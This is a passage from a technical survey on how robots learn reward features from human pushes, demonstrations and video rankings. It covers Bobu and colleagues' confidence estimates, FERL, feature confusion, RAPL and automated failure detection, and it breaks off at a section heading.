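where $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Pressing the cup down reduces its total height, so the weight on height goes up and the robot keeps the cup lower for the rest of the task.

This rule assumes that the person is correcting a feature on the list. Suppose she wants the cup farther from her body, and the list contains only height above the table. Her push goes mostly sideways but also lowers the arm a little, so the robot learns to keep the cup low, and she then has to correct that as well.

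### Judging a push by its effort

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to detect this error. They assumed that people push no harder than they need to. Someone who wants the cup lower will press straight down, so a mostly sideways push probably had another purpose.

The program calculates the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the listed features as much as the actual push $u$ did. It assumes that the person chose among all the pushes with that effect and was less likely to choose a harder one. The probability of the actual push is then proportional to

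$$\beta^{k/2}\,e^{-\beta\lambda(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints), $\lambda$ is how much people mind effort, and $\beta$ is how closely they follow the model. The value of $\beta$ that makes the actual push most probable is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)}.$$

The 2018 paper leaves out $\lambda$. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) added it in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* and extended the method to full demonstrations. They treat $\hat\beta$ as the robot's confidence that its features can explain the push.

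Suppose $\lambda=1$ and a push has two parts, sideways and down, so $k=2$. The robot's only feature is height, which depends only on the downward part.

| Push (sideways, down) | Smallest push with the same effect on height | Confidence $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 3) | (0, 3) | 2 / (2 × 0.09) = 11.1 |
| (3, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) | 2 / (2 × 9) = 0.11 |
| (0.3, 0.03) | (0, 0.03) | 2 / (2 × 0.09) = 11.1 |

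The first push is a slightly crooked attempt to lower the cup, and in the second, the woman moves the cup away from her body. The third goes in the same direction as the second but is ten times gentler, and it scores as high as the first. The formula is unreliable for light touches because it measures the amount of wasted force rather than the fraction of the force that was wasted. The harm is limited because a light touch changes the height very little, and the weights change in proportion to the height change.

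Interpreting a confidence value requires knowing what values are normal. The researchers had 12 people each correct a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup, by changing its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then recalculated $\hat\beta$ for the recorded pushes with different features on the robot's list. Confidence was significantly higher when the list included the feature that the person was correcting (p = .0017). Pushes that corrected an unlisted feature still changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned something false from them.

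The program uses these measurements to estimate the probability $p$ that a listed feature explains a new push, and multiplies the weight update by $p$. The robot learns as before when $p$ is near 1 and learns almost nothing from the push when $p$ is near 0.

Another 12 people tried this on the real arm. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. Estimating confidence brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour when it lacked the feature (p = .001). It made no significant difference when the robot had the feature (p = .9991), so it did little harm there.

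Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = .0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. A robot that ignores a push its features can't account for avoids learning the wrong thing from it, but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

The calibration is also an obstacle to using the program outside the laboratory, because it requires separate measurements for each feature, taken from pushes whose purpose the researchers already know. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet automate this step.

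### Teaching a missing feature

The robot can ask for help with an unexplained push instead of ignoring it. In FERL, the method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks when $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold.

1. The robot asks the person for several *feature traces*. In each one, the person guides the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is absent, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away.
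2. A small neural network learns a number between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
3. The program adds this number to the feature list with a weight of zero.
4. It returns to the original push and updates the weights, now that a feature on the list can explain it.

To train the network, the program compares pairs of positions. The model gives the probability that position $s$ has more of the feature than position $s'$ as

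$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}},$$

where $\phi$ is the network's output. Every earlier position in a trace should beat every later one. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 positions, which gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs per trace. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 more that tell the network that all the starting points should have similar values, and all the end points too. The pairs within a trace overlap heavily, so they are worth much less than 7,500 separate answers, but the person has made only ten short movements.

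A demonstration contains less information about any one feature because it reflects a trade-off among all of them. It also stays near good paths, so it rarely shows what is wrong with holding a cup directly over a laptop.

The researchers compared FERL with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Both methods started with the same known features and lacked one. The demonstrations were longer than FERL's traces, averaging 61 positions, and were chosen to be as informative as possible. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data in all three tasks, and it kept improving with more traces. The other network showed no consistent improvement with more demonstrations. FERL did less well on a complicated feature that penalised hitting either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them, learning only its general shape.

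Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, dragging the arm with a cursor because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. Their features had far smaller errors than untrained networks (p < .0001). The errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers taught (p = .0964), although the researchers expected the participants' features to be somewhat worse, and a study this small could have failed to detect the difference. Rewards built on the participants' features also performed better than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

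In the studies of explanations, people's confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. In this study, participants who taught all three features better than average were also more confident, before seeing any results, that the robot had learned correctly (p = .001).

The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether someone who has just pushed a robot can identify what was missing. FERL assumes that they can. The pilot for the DFA study gives some reason to doubt this, because its participants did no better than chance at listing what a task depended on. But a person who has just moved a cup away from a laptop has a more specific complaint. A vaguer complaint, such as feeling uncomfortable near the robot, may be impossible to express as a movement from more of a feature to less of it.

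### Missing, or badly learned?

FERL treats every push that the robot's existing features can't explain as a sign of a missing feature. But the robot may already have the feature in a form that doesn't work in the new scene. If a person teaches "distance from the laptop" while the laptop is in the middle of the table, the network may learn to avoid the middle of the table. When someone moves the laptop, the robot carries coffee over it, and the person's push matches none of its features. If the robot asked for a new laptop feature each time, it would keep accumulating them.

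Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) distinguish between the two faults in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where "correctional" means that the robot infers the reward from corrections. After an unexplained push near an object that has moved a distance $\Delta$, their program does the following.

1. It shifts the robot's original path and the corrected path back by $\Delta$, to where the object stood in training.
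2. For each feature, it finds the smallest push that would have caused the same change there, and calculates the confidence again.
3. If the confidence is now high for some feature, that feature belongs to the object that moved. The program then moves the feature to the object's new position, using the values it learned around the old one.
4. If the confidence stays low for every feature, the feature is missing, and the robot asks the person to teach it, as in FERL.

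The third step, called data augmentation, reuses old data in a new scene, like the targeted augmentation in DFA. Here, though, the object's position still matters, and the feature has to track it.

In a test of the method, a simulated seven-joint arm carried coffee across a table with a laptop and a vase on it. The robot had learned one feature for each object. After the laptop moved, a person used a cursor to push the arm away from its new position. Both features were zero along the original and corrected paths, so neither could explain the push. Once the program had shifted the paths, the laptop feature totalled 20.13 on the original path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature remained zero on both. The smallest push that would lower the laptop feature by that 1.53 was the one the person had made, so confidence in that feature was high. The vase feature's lack of change required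 no push, so confidence in it was low. The program then moved the laptop feature to the laptop's new position.

This is a single worked scenario, and the paper does not report how often the diagnosis is right, how the method compares with FERL, or what happens when a feature really is missing. The threshold between high and low confidence also has to be tuned in advance. The problem with light touches is more serious here. With the numbers from the earlier example, a push of 0.3 gives a feature that didn't change a confidence of 2 / (2 × 0.09) = 11.1, as high as for a well-aimed push. The program could then attach the vase feature to the laptop. Checking that the feature changed would prevent this.

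The method also assumes that people correct one feature at a time and that the robot can tell which objects have moved. If it can't, the program has to try each possible shift. Lourenço and colleagues deal only with features that fail to follow an object. They leave for future work features that the robot learned wrongly from too little data.

Better evidence shows that continually adding features hurts performance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested a simulated arm on a series of five corrections while the objects around it changed. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and maintained its performance. ALGAE, which can only add features, got worse as corrections accumulated.

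### When the wrong feature explains the push

Both diagnoses start from low confidence, but a missing feature does not always lower the robot's confidence. Suppose the robot in the earlier example has a second feature, the cup's distance from a laptop beside the woman. Her sideways push of (3, 0.3), meant to protect her clothes, also moves the cup away from the laptop. The smallest push with the same effect on that distance is (3, 0), so confidence in the laptop feature is 2 / (2 × 0.09) = 11.1. Because this confidence is high, the robot learns to avoid laptops without asking her anything.

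Bobu and colleagues found this in a 2020 study that used demonstrations instead of pushes. Twelve people moved a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, but none for distance from the person. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some people's paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and the robot became highly confident that avoiding the laptop was the goal. Its confidence stayed low for people whose paths from that position did not avoid the laptop.

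Bobu and Peng call this *feature confusion*. It is the reverse of human noise, which can make a correct feature look wrong.

| | A listed feature explains the push | No listed feature explains the push |
|---|---|---|
| The person's reason is on the list | The robot learns the right thing | The push was clumsy, or the model of how people push is wrong |
| The person's reason is not on the list | Feature confusion | The robot can detect the gap |

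Low confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases in the right-hand column, but repeated pushes can help. Suppose a person who wants the cup lower pushes (1, 3) and then (−1, 3), while someone with an additional reason pushes (1, 3) both times. All four pushes get the same confidence, 1, because the formula squares the wasted force, which removes its direction. The sideways parts of the first person's pushes cancel, which suggests clumsiness, while those of the second person's add up, which suggests that something is missing from the list.

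Even consistent errors can have a cause other than a missing feature. In the 2020 study, people who wanted to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's height at every moment, so its ideal path lowered the cup immediately. This made individual demonstrations look noisy, although the robot already had the right feature. From all 12 demonstrations together, it identified that feature with reasonable confidence.

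The two cases in the left-hand column look identical until the scene changes. If the laptop is moved to the far side of the arm, someone protecting the laptop will push the other way, while someone protecting her clothes will push as before and move the cup towards the laptop. The method for pushes could easily miss this evidence because it evaluates each push separately. The second push changes the distance from the laptop as efficiently as the first, so confidence is high both times, while the two updates to the laptop's weight roughly cancel. The method for demonstrations is better suited to detecting it because it looks for one set of weights that explains everything so far, and its confidence falls when there isn't one.

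Richer features make confusion more likely, because a robot with a feature for almost everything will nearly always find one that fits a person's correction. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit that only more varied input can overcome.

A robot can also learn without a feature list. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score a person's demonstrations and corrections above slightly altered versions of the same movements. The robot can learn tasks that nobody anticipated, and in their user study it learned movements closer to the intended task than imitation-learning methods did. But without a list, the robot cannot report that a feature is missing, and the network may rely on anything that coincides with the corrections. Bobu and Peng describe a way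 to get a warning from networks, which is to train several in the same way and check whether their outputs differ on a new input.

### Recent methods and camera images

Two methods from 2026 avoid some of this ambiguity by using language. In FLEX, a language model reads the user's typed correction and the current feature list, and decides whether the list already covers the correction. If not, it proposes a feature and writes the code for it. "Keep the coffee away from me" mentions the person, so the laptop feature is much less likely to be mistaken for the explanation. FLEX uses the sentence only to choose features, so it ignores the request for a larger weight in "stay even further away from the laptop."

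Merker and colleagues' method assumes that the robot's feature list already includes every relevant feature, so the robot can ask about a feature it has neglected but not about one missing from the list.

Neither method starts from camera images. FLEX works with written descriptions of the objects, and the robot in Merker and colleagues' simulation receives the objects' exact positions. The earlier methods don't start from images either. FERL's networks took either 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and the objects, or the orientation of the gripper, and the researchers left images to future work. Lourenço and colleagues' test requires the distance each object has moved.

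Research on corrections also covers robots that act on images. *OopsieRecover* (2026) concerns corrections to vision-language-action models, learned from what its title calls "semantic interventions". Correcting such a policy's actions is a different task from identifying the feature behind them, because a network trained on images has no list of named features to compare a person's push with. The confidence test would need such a list, or a learned substitute that can describe the scene without being able to explain every push.

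## Can people teach a robot what to look at by comparing videos?

Someone who dislikes the way a robot picks up a bag of crisps may not be able to name the feature that makes the grip wrong, but can still rank a few videos of the robot. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, used such rankings to retrain the robot's visual encoder, the network that turns each camera image into a short list of numbers. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), adjusts the encoder until the distances between encoded videos match the person's ranking. If a cup's colour never affects the ranking, and the videos show enough colours, the encoder should learn to give a red cup and a blue cup nearly the same numbers.

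### Asking which movements are alike

The forerunner of RAPL is *SIRL*, which asks about similarity instead of preference: people pick the two most alike of three arm movements. From their answers, a network $\phi$ learns an encoding of the movements that minimises

$$\max\big(d(\xi_A,\xi_P)-d(\xi_A,\xi_N)+\alpha,\;0\big),$$

where $\xi_A$ and $\xi_P$ are the movements the person paired, $\xi_N$ is the odd one out, $d$ is the squared distance between two encodings, and $\alpha$ is a safety margin. Let $\alpha$ be 1. If the pair lie 1 apart and the odd one out is 4 away, the loss is zero and nothing changes. If the pair lie 3 apart and the odd one out is only 2 away, the loss is 2, and training pulls the pair together and pushes the third movement away. The program does this twice per answer, swapping $\xi_A$ and $\xi_P$, because neither of them is the reference.

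Bobu and her co-authors asked people which movements are similar rather than which they prefer, because a preference reflects only the task at hand. When there is smoke in the kitchen, a person wants the robot's arm high above the table and may not care how close it comes to a laptop. Her preferences would then teach the network to ignore the laptop, even though she will care about it when the robot carries a full mug. Her similarity judgments should still take the laptop into account.

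The method needs a lot of answers, but several people can supply them. In a simulated arm task that described each movement with 2,037 numbers, a network trained on 100 answers did no better than an untrained one, and networks did better only when trained on 500 or 1,000. In the ten-person study, a network trained on nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth person as one whose training included that person's answers. Some participants found their answers depended on the angle from which they viewed the arm, and some struggled to choose when two features differed at once.

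SIRL also took the positions and orientations of the joints and objects as input. This input contains no colours, shadows or wallpaper, so the network never had to learn to ignore them.

### From rankings to a reward

RAPL works on video. It starts from a definition of alignment taken from Sucholutsky and Griffiths, whose study of vision models appeared earlier. For any encoder $\phi$, write $D_\phi(x,y)$ for the distance between videos $x$ and $y$ once it has encoded them. The definition collects every triplet in which the second video is closer to the first than the third is:

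$$S_\phi=\{(x,y,z): D_\phi(x,y)<D_\phi(x,z)\}.$$

The robot's encoder matches the person's representation to the degree that their two sets of comparisons agree. This measure requires only comparisons from the person, whereas the linear-map measure of Bobu and colleagues requires the person's representation as numbers. But 100 videos give 100 × 99 × 98 / 2 = 485,100 comparisons, which is far too many, so RAPL uses a small sample of them.

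1. The person ranks three videos, $\mathbf{o}^i$ best, then $\mathbf{o}^j$, then $\mathbf{o}^k$.
2. The program takes the best video as its reference point and assumes that the second-best should lie closer to it than the worst. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, gives this ranking the probability

$$P=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{e^{-d_{ij}}+e^{-d_{ik}}},$$

   where $d_{ij}$ and $d_{ik}$ are the distances from the best video to the other two. With distances of 1 and 2, the probability is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.14), or about 0.73.
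3. Training adjusts the encoder to make the person's rankings as probable as possible.
4. The program freezes the encoder and rewards the robot for behaviour that resembles a preferred video. The robot then learns by trial and error to maximise that reward.

The distance between two videos comes from *optimal transport*. Each frame in a video gets equal weight, and the method moves the weight from one video's frames to the other's so that the sum of weight times distance between encodings is as small as possible. Suppose the encoder outputs one number per frame, and the best video is (0, 4), the second is (1, 3) and the third is (2, 6). Matching 0 with 1 and 4 with 3 gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, while the opposite matching gives 3, so the second video is at distance 1 from the best. The same procedure puts the third video at distance 2, and these two distances give the 0.73 above.

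The reward for a frame is minus its share of the cost:

$$r(o^t)=-\sum_{t'}c\big(\phi(o^t),\phi(o_+^{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'},$$

where $o_+$ is the preferred video, $c$ is the distance between two encoded frames and $\mu^*$ is the cheapest matching. Each frame of the second video earns −0.5 and each frame of the third earns −1. In the experiments, the program compared each run with the closest of ten expert videos.

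The matching that minimizes the total distance between paired frames ignores their order, so a video played backwards is at distance zero from the original. This is harmless if each frame shows what matters, such as two objects moving side by side. It is a problem if the user cares about speed, or about which of two reversible steps comes first.

The usual alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a network to output the reward directly from the image, so the same few answers must teach it both what matters and how much. RAPL instead computes the reward with a fixed formula and uses all the answers to train the encoder. Tian and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only its last layer, which outputs 32 numbers per image. Training on the rankings can therefore select among features the network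 already detects, much as retraining the last layer did for the waterbird classifier, but it cannot add new ones.

The second step also equates being ranked next with being similar, and the two can come apart. In one of the simulated tasks, the reward is minus the distance between an object and its goal, with a further penalty of 2 if the object is in a forbidden zone. Take three snapshots:

| Snapshot | Distance to goal | In the forbidden zone? | Reward |
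|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | −1 |
| B | 0.5 | Yes | −2.5 |
| C | 3 | No | −3 |

The ranking is A, B, C, so training pulls B towards A. But on the features this person cares about, B differs from A by 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, while C differs from A by only 2. The ranking therefore pushes the encoder to overlook the forbidden zone, whereas a SIRL question would have paired A with C. RAPL did well, so triplets like this can't have dominated, but they would be more common for a user with many separate concerns.

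### What the simulations found

In a two-dimensional test world, RAPL learned a reward from 150 ranked triplets. Policies trained on that reward succeeded about 80% of the time when the user wanted objects kept out of a forbidden zone, and about 60% when the user wanted two objects pushed together instead of one at a time. Policies trained on the true reward did about as well. A method that learned only from videos of successful runs rewarded any progress towards the goal, even through the forbidden zone. A reward learned directly from the rankings was competitive with RAPL in this test world.

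The directly learned reward fell behind on a simulated Franka robot arm, where the user again wanted two objects pushed together. RAPL's policy succeeded about 70% of the time, like a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained on the other learned rewards succeeded about 10% of the time at best. Five of those rewards used the same transport formula as RAPL with different encoders, so RAPL's advantage over them must come from its encoder. The comparison with the directly learned reward is less controlled, because RAPL also used expert videos at every step. Doubling the number of rankings to 300 improved the directly learned reward, but it remained far behind.

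RAPL lost ground gradually as the rankings ran out. Success was about 65% with 100 triplets, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

The test closest to this report's subject added clutter to the table, which held cubes and longer blocks in red, green and the blue of the goal area. The user wanted only the long blocks pushed together, so colour was irrelevant. RAPL's policy succeeded about 65% of the time, again close to the result with the true reward, while the alternatives again reached about 10% at best.

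Tian and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true reward over 100 videos. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards rank the moments of a video in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Source of the reward | Franka arm | Franka arm, coloured clutter | Kuka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Learned directly from the rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
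| General vision model, adapted to images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet encoder, not retrained | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

Clutter lowered the directly learned reward's correlation but did not change RAPL's, as one would expect if RAPL had learned to ignore colour. A correlation of 0.6 still leaves much disagreement, but the policies performed well despite it.

In the last column, a Kuka arm learned from a reward based on rankings of Franka videos. It did about as well as with the true reward, while the alternatives barely succeeded. In the two-dimensional world, a reward learned from videos of a short stick worked better on a longer stick (about 80%) than on the short one (about 60%), because the longer stick is better at keeping objects together. So the encoder had not tied the preference to one robot's appearance. Images showing which regions influenced the encodings support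 this. RAPL's highlighted the objects and the goal, while the directly learned reward's highlighted the arm and the background.

Two features of the experiments limit what they can show. A program ranked the videos using the true reward, so the rankings had none of the errors people make when they misjudge a video, get bored or change their minds. The policies also received the true positions of the objects instead of camera images, so they had no colours to rely on. Tian and colleagues chose this setup to compare rewards without other differences getting in the way. The experiments therefore tested whether the reward depended on irrelevant features, but a good reward does not by itself stop a policy with a camera from depending on them. In the red-square example at the start, a policy that goes to red things would collect the full reward in every training scene.

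### Twenty rankings on a real arm

A year later, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a real user's rankings and a physical robot arm instead of simulated ones. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of crisps by its edges, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. For each task, the researchers trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that deliberately included several ways of doing it. The user then ranked 20 triplets of the policy's own runs.

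Learning by trial and error is slow and risky on a real arm, so they used the RAPL reward differently. It ranked 200 further examples automatically, and those went into *direct preference optimisation*, which fine-tunes a policy on pairs of a better and a worse action sequence. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a sequence under the policy now, divided by its probability before fine-tuning. Training then raises

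$$\frac{\rho_+^{\alpha}}{\rho_+^{\alpha}+\rho_-^{\alpha}},$$

where the plus marks the better sequence, the minus marks the worse one, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the ratios count. With $\alpha=1$, a policy that has doubled the probability of the better sequence and halved that of the worse one scores 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, up from 0.5 at the start.

The researchers ran each policy in 15 arrangements of the scene, and the user graded each run as good or bad. The table gives the share of good runs.

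| How the policy was fine-tuned | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Directly learned reward, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Directly learned reward, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With 15 runs per cell, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two runs, so the averages over the three tasks are more reliable. RAPL and the 100 hand-made rankings both average 0.67, while the directly learned reward with 20 rankings averages 0.27, the same as no fine-tuning. The gap between 0.67 and 0.27 is too wide to be luck, but the gap between RAPL and the directly learned reward with 60 rankings, which averages 0.50, could be luck. A reward based on task progress, which used no rankings, reached 0.6 on the crisps.

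These policies did use cameras, which answers one objection to the simulations, but two others remain. Nobody changed an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the cup, between training and testing. The diffusion policy also had its own visual encoder, separate from the one that the rankings retrained. The rankings taught the reward what to look at, and only the 200 automatic rankings could change what the policy's encoder had learned from the demonstrations.

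Fine-tuning of this kind also selects among behaviours the policy already produces. The cup policy sometimes used the handle, so there was good behaviour to reinforce. When the robot crashes every time it is sent for a glass mug, its owner has only crashes to compare, so she would have to supply a successful run herself, as she does in DFA.

### Getting more from fewer answers

Labelling time is the main constraint. Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 rankings for one task on the real arm took about a day. Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid this constraint, but they disagree about whether to train the encoder on human answers at all.

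In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) do not change the encoder. They use a video model pretrained on a huge collection of clips of everyday human activities to extend a few human labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. Suppose a person prefers clip 2 to clip 1, and two new clips, $a$ and $b$, have no label. Optimal transport matches the new clips to the old ones with weights, for instance 0.4 for $a$ with 1 and for $b$ with 2, and 0.1 for $a$ with 2 and for $b$ with 1. Since 0.4 × 0.4 is larger than 0.1 × 0.1, the program labels $b$ as the clip the person would probably prefer. If the two products are too close, it discards the pair.

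On a real arm with five human labels, this raised success at lifting a banana from 50% to 80%. With ten labels, success at opening a drawer rose from 50% to 70%. Each figure comes from ten trials. In simulation, new lighting, textures and moving backgrounds barely changed average success, which was between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% in the original scenes. But the distractions appeared only in the unlabelled clips that the video model had to match. The simulated policies and reward models learned from the state of the world, as RAPL's policies did, and never processed the altered images.

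This result seems to conflict with RAPL, where comparison methods with off-the-shelf encoders failed, most likely because the preferences differed. A general video model can recognise progress on tasks such as opening a door or lifting a banana. The off-the-shelf encoders did not help when the preference was about how to do the task, such as pushing two objects together instead of separately. When Tian and colleagues removed this grouping preference, so that only progress counted, their progress-based comparison method matched RAPL. Luu and colleagues warn that any bias in the video model can pass into the reward.

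*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also trains its encoder without human labels, on the grounds that each user provides too few and they are too noisy. It trains one shared encoder on unlabelled recordings to predict how the state will change at the next step, then freezes it and uses people's preferences to fit a separate reward for each cluster of users. Predicting these changes rarely requires knowing a mug's colour, which stays the same from one step to the next, so the encoder may discard it. For the same reason, the encoder may discard a warning light that stays red, and it is likely to keep a curtain moving in the background, whether or not the user cares about them.

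*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) gets training data from people without requiring extra effort. In the study, 25 people chose the videos, sounds and head movements that a small wheeled robot would use to signal what it was doing. They browsed up to a hundred options at a time and tried out the ones that interested them. The program treats the options a person tried as similar to one another and different from those they passed over, and trains an encoder with SIRL's loss. Each person tried about 73 options at nine seconds each, while answering a direct question by choosing a favourite from three took 27 seconds.

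When 42 new people ranked signals, encoders trained on this browsing generally predicted their choices better than encoders trained without human data. For head movements, though, an untrained network did just as well. The training also relies on the loose assumption that the options a person skips are alike. Someone who tries three of 100 options may skip some of the other 97 because they are too loud and others because they are dull. Dennler and colleagues also considered only behaviours that completed the task, so this kind of browsing would suit the crisps better than the glass mug.

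### A ranking and a named feature

The owner in the earlier example cares about an object's shape and not its colour. She watches three videos of the robot fetching things and ranks the one with a red square highest. Shape and colour are each coded as +1 or −1, so a difference in either is a distance of 2. One encoder records only shape and another records only colour.

| Second-best video | Worst video | Probability if the encoder uses shape | Probability if it uses colour |
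|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Blue circle | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Blue square | Red circle | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Rankings like the first fit both encoders equally well, no matter how many she gives. A single ranking like the second favours the shape encoder by more than seven to one. Rankings can distinguish the encoders only if the videos separate the two features, and the person doing the ranking has no control over that. RAPL draws its triplets at random from whatever videos exist. If those videos come from a policy running in a home where every square object is red, they will contain the same correlation that misled the policy. DFA's scene editor is meant to produce a video that separates the features.

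Hwang and colleagues tested whether more comparisons help. They used two cubes, and the larger one always had the same colour within a task. Raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely improved the ordinary reward models once the colours were swapped. But when the comparisons came with the reason "the cube is larger", accuracy on the picking task rose from 82% at 1,000 comparisons to 91% at 2,000.

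Training on more varied tasks also reduced the reliance on colour somewhat, even without reasons. The ordinary model that had relied on colour in the camera-image test scored 16.7% when trained on two tasks and 53.3% when trained on four, with the larger cube red in two and blue in two. Adding reasons brought the four-task model to 96%. Hwang and colleagues also tested a background colour that had always accompanied the better runs. When they reversed this pairing in a pushing task, the ordinary single-task model was right 23% of the time and their better method 79%. The reasons in this test varied, with four or five possibilities per task.

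Naming a feature works only if the person can identify it, and the participants in the DFA pilot could not do so unaided. "Ignore the colour" is easy to say, but how to hold a bag of crisps so that nothing breaks is easier to recognise than to describe. A ranking can cover that preference without anyone having to decide which concepts to list. It also gives some information about how much one feature matters relative to another, which a name does not. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that one demonstration is compatible with many sets of features, so it uses the person's words to choose the features and their demonstrations to set the weights. Rankings could replace the demonstrations.

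RAPL and DFA also require different amounts of effort. At 27 seconds a question, ranking the 150 triplets in RAPL's main simulations would take a person a little over an hour, and ranking 20 would take nine minutes. On a real arm, the robot must first produce the videos, and at 200 rankings a day, 20 take about a tenth of a day. A DFA user gives one demonstration, watches two short runs and answers a question about one feature. She can also tell afterwards what she taught the robot. Someone who has ranked 20 triplets has an encoder that outputs 32 unnamed numbers, and can see what it learned only through a map of highlighted image regions, a kind of explanation that left people guessing in the Ms. Pacman study. She would have to hand the robot a mug of another colour and watch to find out whether it now ignores the colour of her mugs.

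## Which parts of the diagnosis still need a person?

An owner who hands her robot mug after mug to find out what it ignores is doing work that a program might do instead. Correcting a policy's reliance on an irrelevant feature takes five steps:

1. noticing that the robot failed
2. supplying the behaviour it should have produced
3. finding the feature that caused the failure
4. judging whether that feature should matter
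5. producing the data that repair the policy

In DFA, the user does the first, second and fourth steps, and checks the program's proposal in the third. Researchers have since published automated substitutes for much of this work. Some run on large pretrained policies and real robot arms, while the user studies of DFA, LGA and PLGA used small policies in simulation.

### Noticing the failure

A vision-language model can watch the robot in the user's place. *Guardian* describes one that compares camera images from before and after each stage of a task and decides whether the stage succeeded. The researchers fine-tuned it on more than 36,000 examples, then tested it on three sets of real recordings it had not trained on. It was right 86%, 85% and 77% of the time, while GPT-4o, with no robot training, scored 80%, 79% and 77%. They tied on the set that most resembles ordinary use, in which a robot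 arm ran its own policy. Half of the examples in that set were failures, so guessing would score 50%.

Language models can also score robot runs too high. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a vision-language model scored about 100 generated videos of robot runs about one point higher than people did, and it sometimes gave credit for runs in which almost nothing had moved.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses the policy's internal activity to raise an alarm. It measures accuracy as the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Accuracy was 0.991 with $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation. On a real arm, it was 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither result rules out chance. A variant chosen in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70 on these tasks. It caught 8 of the 11 stove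 failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on the real arm to the recordings, which had few frames showing the failure because the operator cut each failing run short.

Checkers like these will probably pass some runs that only the user would call failures, such as the one where the robot brings the apples and leaves the oranges.

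### Supplying the right behaviour

DFA requires a demonstration from the user, but a policy that chooses its actions partly at random may succeed on another try. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, ran large policies four times in each difficult scene, kept the shortest successful run and fine-tuned on the collected runs, with no human demonstrations in those scenes. This works only if the policy sometimes succeeds. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has a $1-0.95^4$, or 19%, chance of at least one success in four tries, and a policy that crashes into every glass mug has no chance of producing a successful run to train on.

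A stronger model can also act as the teacher. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that controls a simulated robot by writing and revising programs. On seven tasks it had failed every test. Given strategies and code sketches from Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 342 of 350 tests. When it instead had mistaken conclusions removed from its notes and was made to attempt three different strategies, it succeeded in 9 of 350. The weaker model could use a good strategy but rarely found one itself. A written strategy is less useful to a policy that learns from recorded actions, because something still has to move an arm correctly to produce the recordings.

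### Measuring how far the policy's actions drift

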